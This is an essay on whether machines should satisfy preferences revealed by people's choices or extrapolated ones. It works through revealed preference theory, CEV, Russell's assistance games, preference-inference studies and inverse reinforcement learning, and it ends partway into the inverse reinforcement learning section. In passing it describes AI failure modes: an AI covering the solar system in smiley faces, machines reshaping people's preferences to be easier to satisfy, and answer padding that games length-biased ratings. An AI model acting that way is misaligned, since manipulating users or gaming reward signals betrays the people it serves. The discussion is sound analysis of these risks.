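# Revealed preference as a basis for machine ethics

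## Preferences, choices and what a machine might be told to satisfy

Machine ethics is the study of how a machine that makes decisions ought to act, and of how its designers could get it to act that way. A machine that plans ahead needs a standard for judging which outcomes are better, and somebody has to supply it. One proposal is for the machine to observe what a person chooses, infer what she prefers, and act to satisfy those preferences. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. A rival proposal is for the machine to satisfy the preferences she would hold if she knew more and had thought for longer.

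*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists six goals that writers have suggested for alignment, the work of bringing an AI system's behaviour into line with what people want or value. They are instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A machine aligned with instructions does what its user tells it, while one aligned with intentions does what the user meant. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes alignment with revealed preferences as the case in which "the agent does what my behaviour reveals I prefer". *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names the computer scientist Stuart Russell among those who want machines to aim at human preferences.

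In a comment on the essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave one reason to start from preferences instead of writing down rules or programming in a moral theory. Rules cover only what their writers foresaw. A user who asks for "that glass" may get a glass of bleach because nobody thought to write a rule about bleach. The things people value also seem not to reduce to one another (the philosopher William Frankena's list of goods includes life, health, pleasure, happiness and many others), so a designer who lists them by hand may well leave one out. To use a moral theory, somebody has to turn it into something a computer can evaluate. Yudkowsky compares proposing a theory without doing this to a philosophy student advising a chess programmer to have the program make "good moves", when the programmer needs a test that the program can run on a position.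 If a machine can observe and predict a person's decisions, the programmer at least has somewhere to start.

*Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, warns that ancient Greeks who had to program a powerful machine might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Yudkowsky and Arbital both argue for the rival proposal, which is based on better-informed preferences. Their objection to hand-written lists equally supports learning from behaviour, but the Greek example does not, since the Greeks' behaviour presumably showed the same taste for battle.

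The field also works mostly with preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most of them never define a value and use preferences as a stand-in. They trace the standard way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers and training pushes the system towards the ones they favour, back to the economists' theory of revealed preference. The prevalence of preferences in their sample is partly to be expected, because they gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known ones, all about training on human feedback. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the preference-based approach, which it calls "preferentist", and sets out the approach's thesis for a single user: a system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences.

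### Rankings and numbers

Philosophers and economists use "preference" to mean a comparison that somebody makes. Mira has a preference if she likes tea more than coffee, but not merely because she likes tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to someone, so a claim that tea itself is better than coffee does not state a preference.

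The usual notation writes $x \succcurlyeq y$ for "this person holds $x$ to be at least as good as $y$". If $x \succcurlyeq y$ holds and $y \succcurlyeq x$ does not, she strictly prefers $x$, written $x \succ y$. If both hold she is indifferent. Economists generally reserve the term *preference relation* for a set of such comparisons with two properties. It is complete, meaning that for any two options at least one of $x \succcurlyeq y$ and $y \succcurlyeq x$ holds. And it is transitive:

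$$x \succcurlyeq y \ \text{ and } \ y \succcurlyeq z \ \text{ together imply } \ x \succcurlyeq z.$$

Completeness and transitivity are both idealisations. Someone who knows which of five desserts she wants need not rank the other four, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity can fail too, though it seems safer. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, suppose the first has no sugar and each of the others has one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between adjacent cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them. Transitivity implies that she is also indifferent between the first cup and the last, which she is not.

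A *utility function* puts the ranking into numbers. It assigns a number $u(x)$ to each option so that

$$u(x) > u(y) \ \text{ exactly when } \ x \succ y.$$

If somebody ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, a utility function can represent those preferences with the numbers 3, 2 and 1, or equally well with 900, 7 and 0, because only the order of the numbers matters. Such numbers exist only if the preferences are transitive. A person who strictly preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would need a number for tea that was larger than itself. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite list of options has a utility function, and a machine that maximises this function picks the highest-ranked option.

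Measuring how much more a person wants tea than coffee takes more evidence than a simple choice between the two. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used choices involving gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a coin toss that gives her tea on heads and water on tails. Set $u(\text{tea}) = 1$ and $u(\text{water}) = 0$. The value of the toss is the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0$, so $u(\text{coffee}) = \tfrac12$, halfway between water and tea. These numbers don't measure pleasure, although "utility" once meant pleasure.

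The simplest way to learn someone's preferences is to ask. A *stated preference* is a preference that a person reports in words, and it can concern things nobody gets to choose, such as which lottery prize they would like to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such an answer can be taken either as a report by someone with privileged access to her own mind or as one more piece of behaviour, to be weighed along with the rest.

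### What a purchase reveals

Economists before the twentieth century largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure, and that the amount of pleasure on offer explains the choice. Vilfredo Pareto objected that no one had an accurate way to measure these amounts, and said economists should make do with rankings. In a 1938 article on the theory of consumer's choice, the American economist Paul Samuelson thought Pareto had not gone far enough, because the rankings still rested on assumptions about how a consumer would trade one good for another. If economists cannot know by introspection how utility behaves, he argued, many will doubt that they can know these trades by introspection either. He wanted to "start anew" and define preference through choice alone.

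His idea fits in a few lines. A consumer buys a bundle of goods $x$ at prices at which another bundle, $y$, would have cost her the same or less. She could have had $y$ and she took $x$. Her purchase therefore reveals a preference for $x$ over $y$. With $p$ for the list of prices and $p \cdot x$ for what $x$ costs at those prices, the condition is that she buys $x$ and

$$p \cdot x \geq p \cdot y.$$

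The inference holds only if $y$ is affordable. A shopper who walks past champagne she can't afford hasn't shown that she prefers something else.

The *weak axiom of revealed preference* is a consistency condition on this evidence. In words: a person whose purchase has revealed a preference for $x$ over some different bundle $y$ never makes a purchase that reveals a preference for $y$ over $x$. In symbols, if she buys $x$ at prices $p$ and buys $y$ at prices $q$, then

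$$p \cdot x \geq p \cdot y \ \text{ implies } \ q \cdot x > q \cdot y.$$

So whenever she settles for $y$, bundle $x$ must have cost more than she spent.

Let $x$ be four packets of tea and one of coffee, and $y$ one packet of tea and two of coffee. In the first week tea costs £1 a packet and coffee £2, so $x$ costs £6 and $y$ £5. She buys $x$, revealing that she prefers it to $y$. In the second week tea costs £2 and coffee £1, and she buys $y$ for £4. This is consistent with her first choice because $x$ now costs £9, more than she spent. In the third week tea costs £1 and coffee £4, and she buys $y$ for £9 even though $x$ costs only £8. This breaks the axiom, so no single ranking of $x$ and $y$ can explain her purchases in both the first and third weeks.

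The weak axiom can be stated without prices. Let $C(A)$ be the set of options that a person is willing to choose from a menu $A$. Under the axiom, if $x$ and $y$ are both on menus $A$ and $B$, $x$ is in $C(A)$, and $y$ is in $C(B)$, then $x$ is also in $C(B)$. For example, if tea is the only thing she is willing to take from a menu of tea and coffee today, she cannot take coffee from the same menu tomorrow. If she is indifferent, $C$ contains both drinks and she may take either.

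Because the weak axiom compares only two options at a time, it may not rule out a longer cycle, in which $x$ is revealed preferred to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Economists therefore introduced a generalised axiom, which excludes cycles of any length if at least one step is strict (a step is strict when the rejected bundle was cheaper than the chosen one, so that she could have bought it and kept some money). *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the results that follow from this axiom. The central one is Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a finite record of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if there is a continuous utility function, increasing in every good, that each purchase maximises within its budget.

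Samuelson wanted to replace talk of what goes on in people's heads with talk of their choices. Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the prevailing view in economics now treats a preference as a psychological ranking and a choice as evidence of that ranking. This is also the sense of "revealed preference" that matters for machine ethics, because a machine can misread someone's preferences only if they are distinct from her choices.

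### What a person would want on reflection

Extrapolation means working out what a person would want if she knew more and had reflected further. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. It is actually in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, so handing him box A would not help him. Fred might also want something different if he thought for another week, or if he were more the kind of person he wishes he were. In another example, Fred decides to kill a man named Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. He actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky grades such corrections by "distance". Fred would readily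 accept a short-distance correction if somebody explained it, but he would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and the present Fred would find the result of a long-distance one incomprehensible. The word "coherent" in the title refers to merging many people's volitions, though extrapolation can be done for one person alone.

In his comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky sketches how a machine could work out what a person would choose if she had more accurate beliefs. The machine first builds a model that predicts her decisions. If she mistakes bleach for water, an accurate model predicts that she will drink the bleach. The machine then separates her values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The model now predicts that she would choose water. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate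 model of a real person would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice out of it is not trivial.

Philosophers had worked on the same thought for decades, mostly to explain what a person's good consists in. Richard Brandt, in 1979, gave authority to the desires that would survive if a person confronted the relevant facts fully and vividly. For Peter Railton, writing in 1986, a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want his *actual* self to want. The two selves have different needs. A man who already knew everything would not need a map, but he would want his lost and ignorant self to have one. Railton took the idea from ordinary doubt. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Ideal Decisions* (2005), he describes someone who desires a thing but wonders whether it is really part of her good, typically because she feels that she knows too little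 about it, herself or her world. For David Lewis, writing in 1989, a thing is a value if people would desire to desire it once they had imagined it as fully as possible. The AI Safety Book's *Preferences*, from a recent textbook, brings these accounts into machine ethics as "idealized preferences", which it sets beside stated and revealed ones.

### Crisps and fruit

A simple example shows how these ideas differ. Mira chooses between crisps and fruit on ten evenings and takes crisps eight times. On four Sundays she chooses between the same two snacks for the week ahead, and each time she orders only fruit. A household machine has to decide what to stock.

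The machine would buy mostly crisps if it went by Mira's evening choices, and fruit if it went by her Sunday ones. Both are records of what she chose, so "follow her revealed preferences" does not yet settle which it should do. The evening choices alone already raise a problem for the weak axiom. From what looks like the same pair of options, she has sometimes taken one and sometimes the other, which the axiom allows only if she is indifferent, and eight to two is an odd record for someone who is indifferent. Mira has said nothing, so the machine has no stated preference to use. It could try extrapolating from her choices, but it isn't obvious what there is to correct. Fred was wrong about a box, whereas Mira, as far as anyone can tell, knows what crisps and fruit are. Her Sunday choices may express a desire about her own desires, a wish to be someone who wants fruit in the evening, and perhaps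 that should count for more than the evening choices. Or perhaps a week's supply and tonight's snack are simply different things to want.

Which preference should the machine attribute to her, and is that the one it should satisfy?

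## The case for reading preferences from behaviour instead of extrapolating them

A machine that goes by Mira's choices has ten evenings and four Sundays of evidence. A machine that goes by what she would want on reflection has the same evidence, and must then work out what a better-informed and more thoughtful Mira would want. Much of the case for revealed preferences comes from the cost of that extra step. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

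1. A machine needs a target that it can compute from evidence.
2. Behaviour is plentiful, and a machine can observe it.
3. To extrapolate, a designer has to choose a standard of idealisation (how much the person is to know, how long and how well she is to think), and the machine has to simulate somebody who does not exist.
4. Inferring preferences from behaviour is therefore simpler than extrapolating them, and it leaves less for the designer to decide.

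Different writers supply different parts of this, and some of the support comes from people who favour extrapolation.

### A target the machine can compute

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disliked Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In a forum post called *CEV-inspired models*, written no later than early 2012, he complained that people were arguing about extrapolation without a model of it. He wrote that he could construct a series of steps from his own preferences to wanting the death of the universe. He thought this no more credible than somebody else's assurance that extrapolation would solve every problem, since neither of them had a procedure to point to. He argued that even a bad model would be an advance because people could improve it.

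He offered one himself, in three steps, and called it simplistic. In the first step, *volition*, the machine starts from a person's revealed preferences and adds "hypothetical revealed preferences", the choices it calculates she would make in situations she has not faced.

Armstrong's second step, *extrapolation*, removes two kinds of inconsistency, failures of transitivity and failures of independence. Independence is a condition on choices between gambles. Suppose somebody takes £30 for certain over an 80% chance of £40. If she maximises average utility, and £0 has utility 0, then $u(30) > 0.8\,u(40)$. Now cut both chances to a quarter, so that she chooses between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40. Dividing the inequality by four gives $0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$, so she should choose the chance of £30, but many people switch. When the machine finds such a conflict, it uses the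 person's higher-order desires to work out how she would resolve it if asked. If she doesn't know why the conflict matters, the machine works out which of several consistent sets of preferences, all derived from her own choices, she would pick. Armstrong then sets aside a few complications, such as people who refuse to choose, and assumes that everyone now has a utility function.

The third step is *coherence*, which merges many people's preferences. The machine rescales each utility function,

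$$\hat u(x) = \frac{u(x) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}},$$

where $u_{\max}$ is the expected utility the person would get if the machine did exactly what she wanted, and $u_{\min}$ what she would get if it worked completely against her. It then adds the results. With only one person there is nothing to add, and the model comes down to observed choices, predicted choices and a repair. Armstrong's "extrapolation" is much thinner than Yudkowsky's. Nobody in it grows wiser or becomes more the person she wishes she were.

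Russell gives a different argument for relying on behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. He is arguing against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which designers write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks designers have very little chance of writing down the objective completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a chessboard.

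The uncertainty matters only because the machine can learn more. Suppose Mira's household machine assigns a 70% probability to her preferring crisps and 30% to her preferring fruit. If it could never get more evidence, it could average over the two possibilities and stock crisps, just as it would if it were sure she preferred them. If it can watch her again tomorrow, it does better to buy one day's supply of each. Russell and his colleagues formalise this as an *assistance game*. A human and a robot act in the same setting and get the same payoff, which depends on the human's preferences, known only to the human. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have and revises these probabilities as the two interact. Under certain assumptions about the starting probabilities, the robot is on average never worse for the human than no robot, and it has no incentive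 to stop her switching it off.

Russell's principles make behaviour the evidence for preferences, but they don't rule out extrapolation, because they don't specify which preferences it is evidence for. A machine could follow all three principles and still use Mira's choices to estimate what she would want if she knew more.

Yudkowsky accepts that a target has to be computable. He calls the procedure that turns knowledge of Fred into Fred's volition a "dynamic", and concedes that for now its workings are "something complicated". He also warns that the label guarantees nothing, since somebody could give the same name to a procedure that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves. He thinks ordinary programming could never produce a dynamic that actually finds Fred's volition, and that designers would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to extrapolate.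 Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* accordingly reserves the proposal for an extremely advanced system whose makers are extremely confident that they can align it on complicated targets. For anyone who lacks such a system or that confidence, the premise that a target must be computable counts heavily against extrapolation, though it counts less against extrapolation as a distant goal.

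Many bad targets are computable too. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI trained to make humans smile, which is a behaviour a machine can count. The AI ends up covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

### How much a machine can learn from choices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists four advantages of revealed preferences. They could help a machine react appropriately in real time, and they could make it sensitive to what other people want, so that it avoids doing things nobody wanted. The data are also available to the machine, and welfare economists have studied the method at length. Only the last two advantages favour behaviour over extrapolation. The first two are advantages over waiting for instructions, since a machine that already had a model of someone's extrapolated preferences could also react in real time and be just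 as considerate of other people. Gabriel also has moral doubts about the approach, and he notes that there is little behavioural data on situations people seldom meet, such as emergencies.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared choices with written instructions as evidence of people's preferences. The study recruited American adults online and analysed the results of 267. Each participant first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Then, with those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose on their behalf. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs. One agent was given only the participant's first 13 choices and another only the instructions; both ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Either agent's decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so participants had reason to take both tasks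 seriously.

The agent with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the new ones, and the agent with the instructions predicted 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%, so seeing her choices improved accuracy by nine percentage points and seeing her instructions improved it by six. An agent given only two choices matched the one with the instructions, as long as those choices came from the hard questions or from those that test for reversals like the one with £30 and £40. With two choices from easy questions, in which one lottery was plainly better, the agent scored only 68%. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so the agent used the choices about as well as the standard model did.

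The subjects seem to have had trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's 13 choices, an agent following them predicted with 73% accuracy, about as well as an agent given the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were more than six times as long as the subjects' own. In a repeat of the analysis, instructions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the human ones. The subjects were also poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance.

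In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) describe an older experiment that also supports reading preferences from behaviour, although they go on to argue for extrapolation. Researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked each man to point to the face he found more attractive. They then handed him a photograph and asked why he had chosen it, but sometimes they had switched it for the one he rejected. Very few men noticed the switch. The rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and a man who had chosen a solemn-looking woman might praise the other woman's smile. This is evidence against relying on stated preferences, and to some extent against relying on revealed ones, since a man who defends the rejected face so readily may not have cared much which he picked.

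*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a second study, found far less to gain from knowing the individual. It reanalysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Participants first scored how much they cared about seven qualities, such as being factual or creative. They then held a handful of conversations, in each of which up to four models answered their opening message and they rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues tried to predict which of two answers a participant would rate higher in a conversation they had not used for fitting.

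A model that applied the same weights to everybody ordered 65.8% of the pairs correctly. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, and the priorities people had stated at the start gave no detectable improvement. A more flexible model that still used no information about individuals gained 1.11 points. People did differ from one another in lasting ways, above all in how much they rewarded length, but each person's record was too small to estimate that person's weights reliably. The median participant held six conversations, and when Chen and colleagues estimated the same person's weights from two halves of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

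These results are more consistent than they look, because the studies differed in design. Ellis and Huang chose their lotteries to make the answers informative, and gave exact prizes and probabilities. The people in the other dataset typed whatever they liked, and the answers they compared differed in many ways at once. The baselines also differed. The 65% in the lottery experiment came from an AI that had seen nobody's choices, and a model fitted to the other subjects might have closed part of the nine-point gap. Designers have plenty of behaviour to learn from if they can ask well-chosen questions or want to know about people in general, but there may be rather little that shows one person's tastes in ordinary life.

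Both studies also score a method by how well it predicts, but a method can predict well without identifying what anyone wants. Among answers to the same message, an increase in length of one standard deviation was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, and people also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. One reader may rate longer answers higher because she wants detail, and another because they look well researched. Their ratings would be the same, but a machine that pads its answers would give the second reader nothing she wanted.

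The lottery experiment has a version of this problem. The advantage of choices over instructions was largest for people whose first 13 choices contained the most reversals. Each extra reversal was associated with a loss of 4.1 points for the agent given instructions, but only 2.6 for the agent given choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. They may be right, but if the reversals are mistakes, the agent given choices scored higher partly because it copied the mistakes more faithfully. Any instruction about how a person would *like* to choose is also bound to lose points on this kind of test. If Mira had written "buy me fruit", an agent that obeyed her would have matched her choices on only two of the ten evenings. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preference may be unclear when her words and choices diverge,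 for instance because she gives too much weight to the present.

### Fred's box and the case for extrapolating

The simplest case for extrapolating preferences is Fred, who mistakenly asks for an empty box. A machine that delivers whatever people choose will give it to him. Yudkowsky points out that Fred will be disappointed when he opens it and will predictably wish he had chosen differently.

Someone who favours revealed preferences can answer this example. Fred chose box A believing the diamond was inside, which is evidence that he prefers diamonds. A machine that infers his preference from both the choice and the belief will hand over box B, without imagining a wiser Fred. The same answer covers another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which somebody plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see a simpler way using three ropes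 and a teddy bear. He wants the banana throughout, and better information changes only how he would get it.

The answer fails where reflection would change the goal, as it would for the Fred who plans to kill Steve. Muehlhauser and Helm build their case on such goals. They propose that a machine should aim at the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired their desires in ways they approve of. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. In it, a person's particular preferences and her general views about what to prefer have been adjusted to fit each other.

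Muehlhauser and Helm claim six advantages for extrapolating preferences. The machine would serve what a person would want after reflection instead of what she happens to want today. Moral progress could continue, whereas a fixed list of present values would halt it. Reflection might resolve the contradictions among a person's preferences. It might also simplify them, and Muehlhauser and Helm ask whether anyone would still demand regular ice cream if she could choose her preferences instead of taking them from evolution and upbringing. Simpler and more consistent values would be easier to write into a machine's goals. Finally, different people's values might become more alike.

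Moral progress is the hardest of these to get from behaviour. A machine that keeps watching Mira will follow her tastes as they change, whether for better or worse. The claims about contradiction and simplicity are guesses, which Muehlhauser and Helm word with "may" and "might". A person who reflects can just as well discover distinctions she had overlooked and end up with more complicated values. If the claims are right, though, the argument from simplicity is weaker, because the simpler method would give the machine a messier set of values to follow.

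They also give a reason to distrust present desires as a goal for a very powerful machine. People's preferences are incoherent, so no possible world satisfies all of them. A machine that had to maximise the satisfaction of desires might find it easier to rewire everybody to be content lying on the ground. Russell thinks a milder case has already happened, in which social media algorithms that choose content to get clicks learn to make their users more predictable in what they click. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists as an open problem how to ensure that machines have no incentive to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. A designer could tie the machine to the preferences Mira had before it arrived, but then it would ignore later changes of mind that were entirely her own.

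### What extrapolation costs

Muehlhauser and Helm leave several questions about extrapolation open. They ask which method a designer should use and why, whether extrapolating a person's present values would produce a unique set of final values, whether a computer could do the extrapolation, and whether it could do so without unacceptable harm. They also don't know how much an imperfect extrapolation would distort the result. These open questions support the premise that extrapolation demands a great deal.

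They also ask how to get a coherent set of values out of the human brain. Both sides face this question, because a machine has to find out what Mira's preferences are before it can improve on them. Extrapolation therefore requires all the work of inference and more. This is perhaps the best version of the argument from simplicity, though the two stages may not be fully separate. Muehlhauser and Helm point to brain research that distinguishes a habitual system, which repeats whatever worked before, from a deliberate one that works towards goals. They suggest that the deliberate system might contain a consistent utility function, while habit interferes with people's choices. On that account, Mira's evening crisps could be mere habit. But they give priority to the deliberate system because people would endorse it on reflection, so inferring preferences this way already involves a judgement about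 reflection.

Yudkowsky's example shows how hard the later stages of extrapolation could get. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and we want to know what program he would want a powerful AI to run. He would need years of education to answer. Different versions of Fred who went through it would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". He calls self-contradiction "muddle", as when a man would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

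Critics make both points. *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, a short LessWrong entry, reports an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Because people are inconsistent, there could be many ways to extrapolate any one person, and somebody would have to choose among the results or combine them. Goertzel would instead combine the goals and beliefs that people have now. *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* argues that Yudkowsky's proposal lacks a theory of what in a person can become wise, so a designer doesn't know what to put in the model before running it forward. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* adds that a designer has to correct observed preferences to get informed ones, and the approach then no longer rests on observation alone. Armstrong's repair of inconsistent choices is also a correction of this kind, though a weak one.

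Yudkowsky answers the worry about standards by letting the person set them. His procedure would establish whether Fred wants a given desire to count before establishing what Fred wants. A commenter on *CEV-inspired models* proposed something similar. Designers would build a rough first version, ask it how the second version should handle conflicting preferences, unimaginable outcomes and the choice between stated and revealed preferences, and then repeat the process. The commenter acknowledged that the series might settle down, swing back and forth, or diverge to somewhere unreasonable, and that where it settled could depend on the first version, which the designer still chooses.

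Yudkowsky responds to the worry about simulation by asking the machine to be cautious. When spread and muddle grow too large, it should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. He would also give a person's distant future selves more power to forbid than to command. If there were an 80% chance that they would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can follow, that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Rules like these make errors in the simulation less dangerous, but they also give the designer more to get right.

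Yudkowsky thinks friends shouldn't act on even medium-distance extrapolations of each other's wishes. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people extrapolate one another badly and are too fond of interfering for someone else's good. Yudkowsky doesn't extend this rule to a very powerful machine. He thinks a genie that explained to Fred why his wish was deadly, then granted it when he insisted, would be little different from a murder weapon. Both positions seem right, so a designer has no easy default.

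### Choices in situations nobody has met

The third premise objects to extrapolation because it requires simulation, but Armstrong's model requires simulation too. His first step fills the gaps in a person's record by predicting choices she has never made. Mira has never had to choose between crisps and dried mango, so the machine computes which she would take. Like extrapolation, this relies on a version of Mira who does not exist.

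One reader of Armstrong's post asked why he used revealed preferences at all, instead of simulating the person until she reaches reflective equilibrium and then asking which preferences she endorses. Another reader also wanted extrapolation to come before volition. Armstrong answered that this was possible but harder to define, since somebody has to say what counts as a reflective equilibrium, and harder to model.

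He has a good point about situations close to ordinary life. His machine changes the situation but not the person, so somebody can check its prediction by offering Mira the mango. The second set of lotteries in Ellis and Huang's experiment was this kind of check. Nobody can run a similar check on what Mira would want at the end of ideal reflection, because there is no agreed sign that she has reached it.

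The contrast fades as the situations become stranger. To choose between two unfamiliar futures, Mira would need somebody to describe them and some time to think, and her answer could depend on both. A designer who decides how much the simulated Mira hears and how long she deliberates has chosen a standard of idealisation, though perhaps a modest one. Whether hypothetical choices are reliable at all is a separate question. Repairing inconsistencies goes a little further, because the machine then predicts what Mira would say about conflicts she may never have noticed.

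The argument from simplicity therefore supports only a comparison of degree. Working from behaviour takes fewer assumptions about the person, and experiments can test more of them. For a designer who cannot yet build anything like Yudkowsky's procedure, that advantage is probably decisive. But a method that is easy to build and test can still give answers some way from what Mira wants. It also leaves the designer with more to decide than the argument's conclusion suggests. Before the household machine can infer anything, somebody has to decide whether Mira's Sunday orders and her evening snacks are evidence about the same preference.

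## How preferences are computed from choices, and why many answers fit

To infer Mira's preference from her evening choices, the household machine needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Her record is mixed, so the machine can't assume that she always takes the snack she likes better. Most methods assume that people choose the options they like better more often, but not always. The designer first picks a *choice procedure*, the process that turns a person's preferences and beliefs into actions, including errors. The designer then calculates how probable each choice would be if the person had a particular utility function. The machine looks for the utility functions that make the observed choices likely.

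### Mira's evenings in numbers

The usual choice procedure is the *noisy-choice model*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. When a person picks from a menu $A$, the probability that she takes option $c$ is proportional to $e^{\beta u(c)}$:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta u(c)}}{\sum_{a \in A} e^{\beta u(a)}}.$$

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what is better by her own ranking. With $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and with a very large $\beta$ she almost always picks the best option. The sizes of the utilities now matter as well as their order, because a wider gap between two options makes her less likely to choose the worse one.

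For Mira's two snacks, dividing one probability by the other gives

$$\frac{P(\text{crisps})}{P(\text{fruit})} = e^{g}, \qquad g = \beta\,[u(\text{crisps}) - u(\text{fruit})],$$

where $g$ is the scaled utility gap. If she takes crisps with probability $q$ each evening, the probability of her record of eight crisps and two fruit, in the order in which they happened, is $q^8(1-q)^2$. This is largest at $q = 0.8$. Crisps are then four times as probable as fruit, so $g = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The calculation uses the evenings alone, since pooling them with her conflicting Sunday orders would take a further assumption.

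Ten evenings give only a rough estimate of the size of the gap. If Mira were indifferent ($g = 0$), her record would be about a seventh as probable as it is under the best estimate, and a gap of 3.3 fits her record about as well as indifference does. The direction of her preference is much clearer. Her record is $4^6$, or 4,096, times as probable if the gap is $\ln 4$ in favour of crisps as it is if the gap is $\ln 4$ in favour of fruit. A machine that initially gave these two possibilities 70% and 30% would end up almost certain that she prefers crisps, provided it correctly assumed that she tends to choose what she prefers.

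The gap is "scaled" because the choices reveal only $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in utility. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a very rational player with little at stake behaves like a very irrational one with a lot at stake. Mira may care little about snacks but choose carefully, or care a lot but choose carelessly. To weigh her taste in snacks against her wish for a quiet evening, the machine would have to assume something about how carefully she chooses in each case.

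Economists and computer scientists also interpret the formula differently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' version, the person always takes the best option, but part of each option's value to her changes between occasions in ways the observer cannot see. If this hidden part follows a certain probability distribution, it produces exactly the noisy-choice formula. Some computer scientists instead treat the variation as error. Mira's choices fit both interpretations equally well. On the economists' reading, she was right to take fruit on those two evenings (perhaps after a heavy lunch), and the machine should keep some in the house. On the other reading, she made a mistake both times.

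### From single choices to sequences

Many actions matter mainly for what they lead to. Somebody who walks across town to a bakery, for example, may hate the walk. *Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the inference of preferences from single choices to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from the behaviour.

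The person moves between states, and in each state $s$ she takes an action $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$ with some probability. Her reward function $r$ attaches a number to each action in each state. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of where it takes her:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Here $V(s')$ is the reward she can expect to collect from $s'$ onwards, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The noisy-choice formula applies as before, with $Q(s,a)$ in place of $u(c)$.

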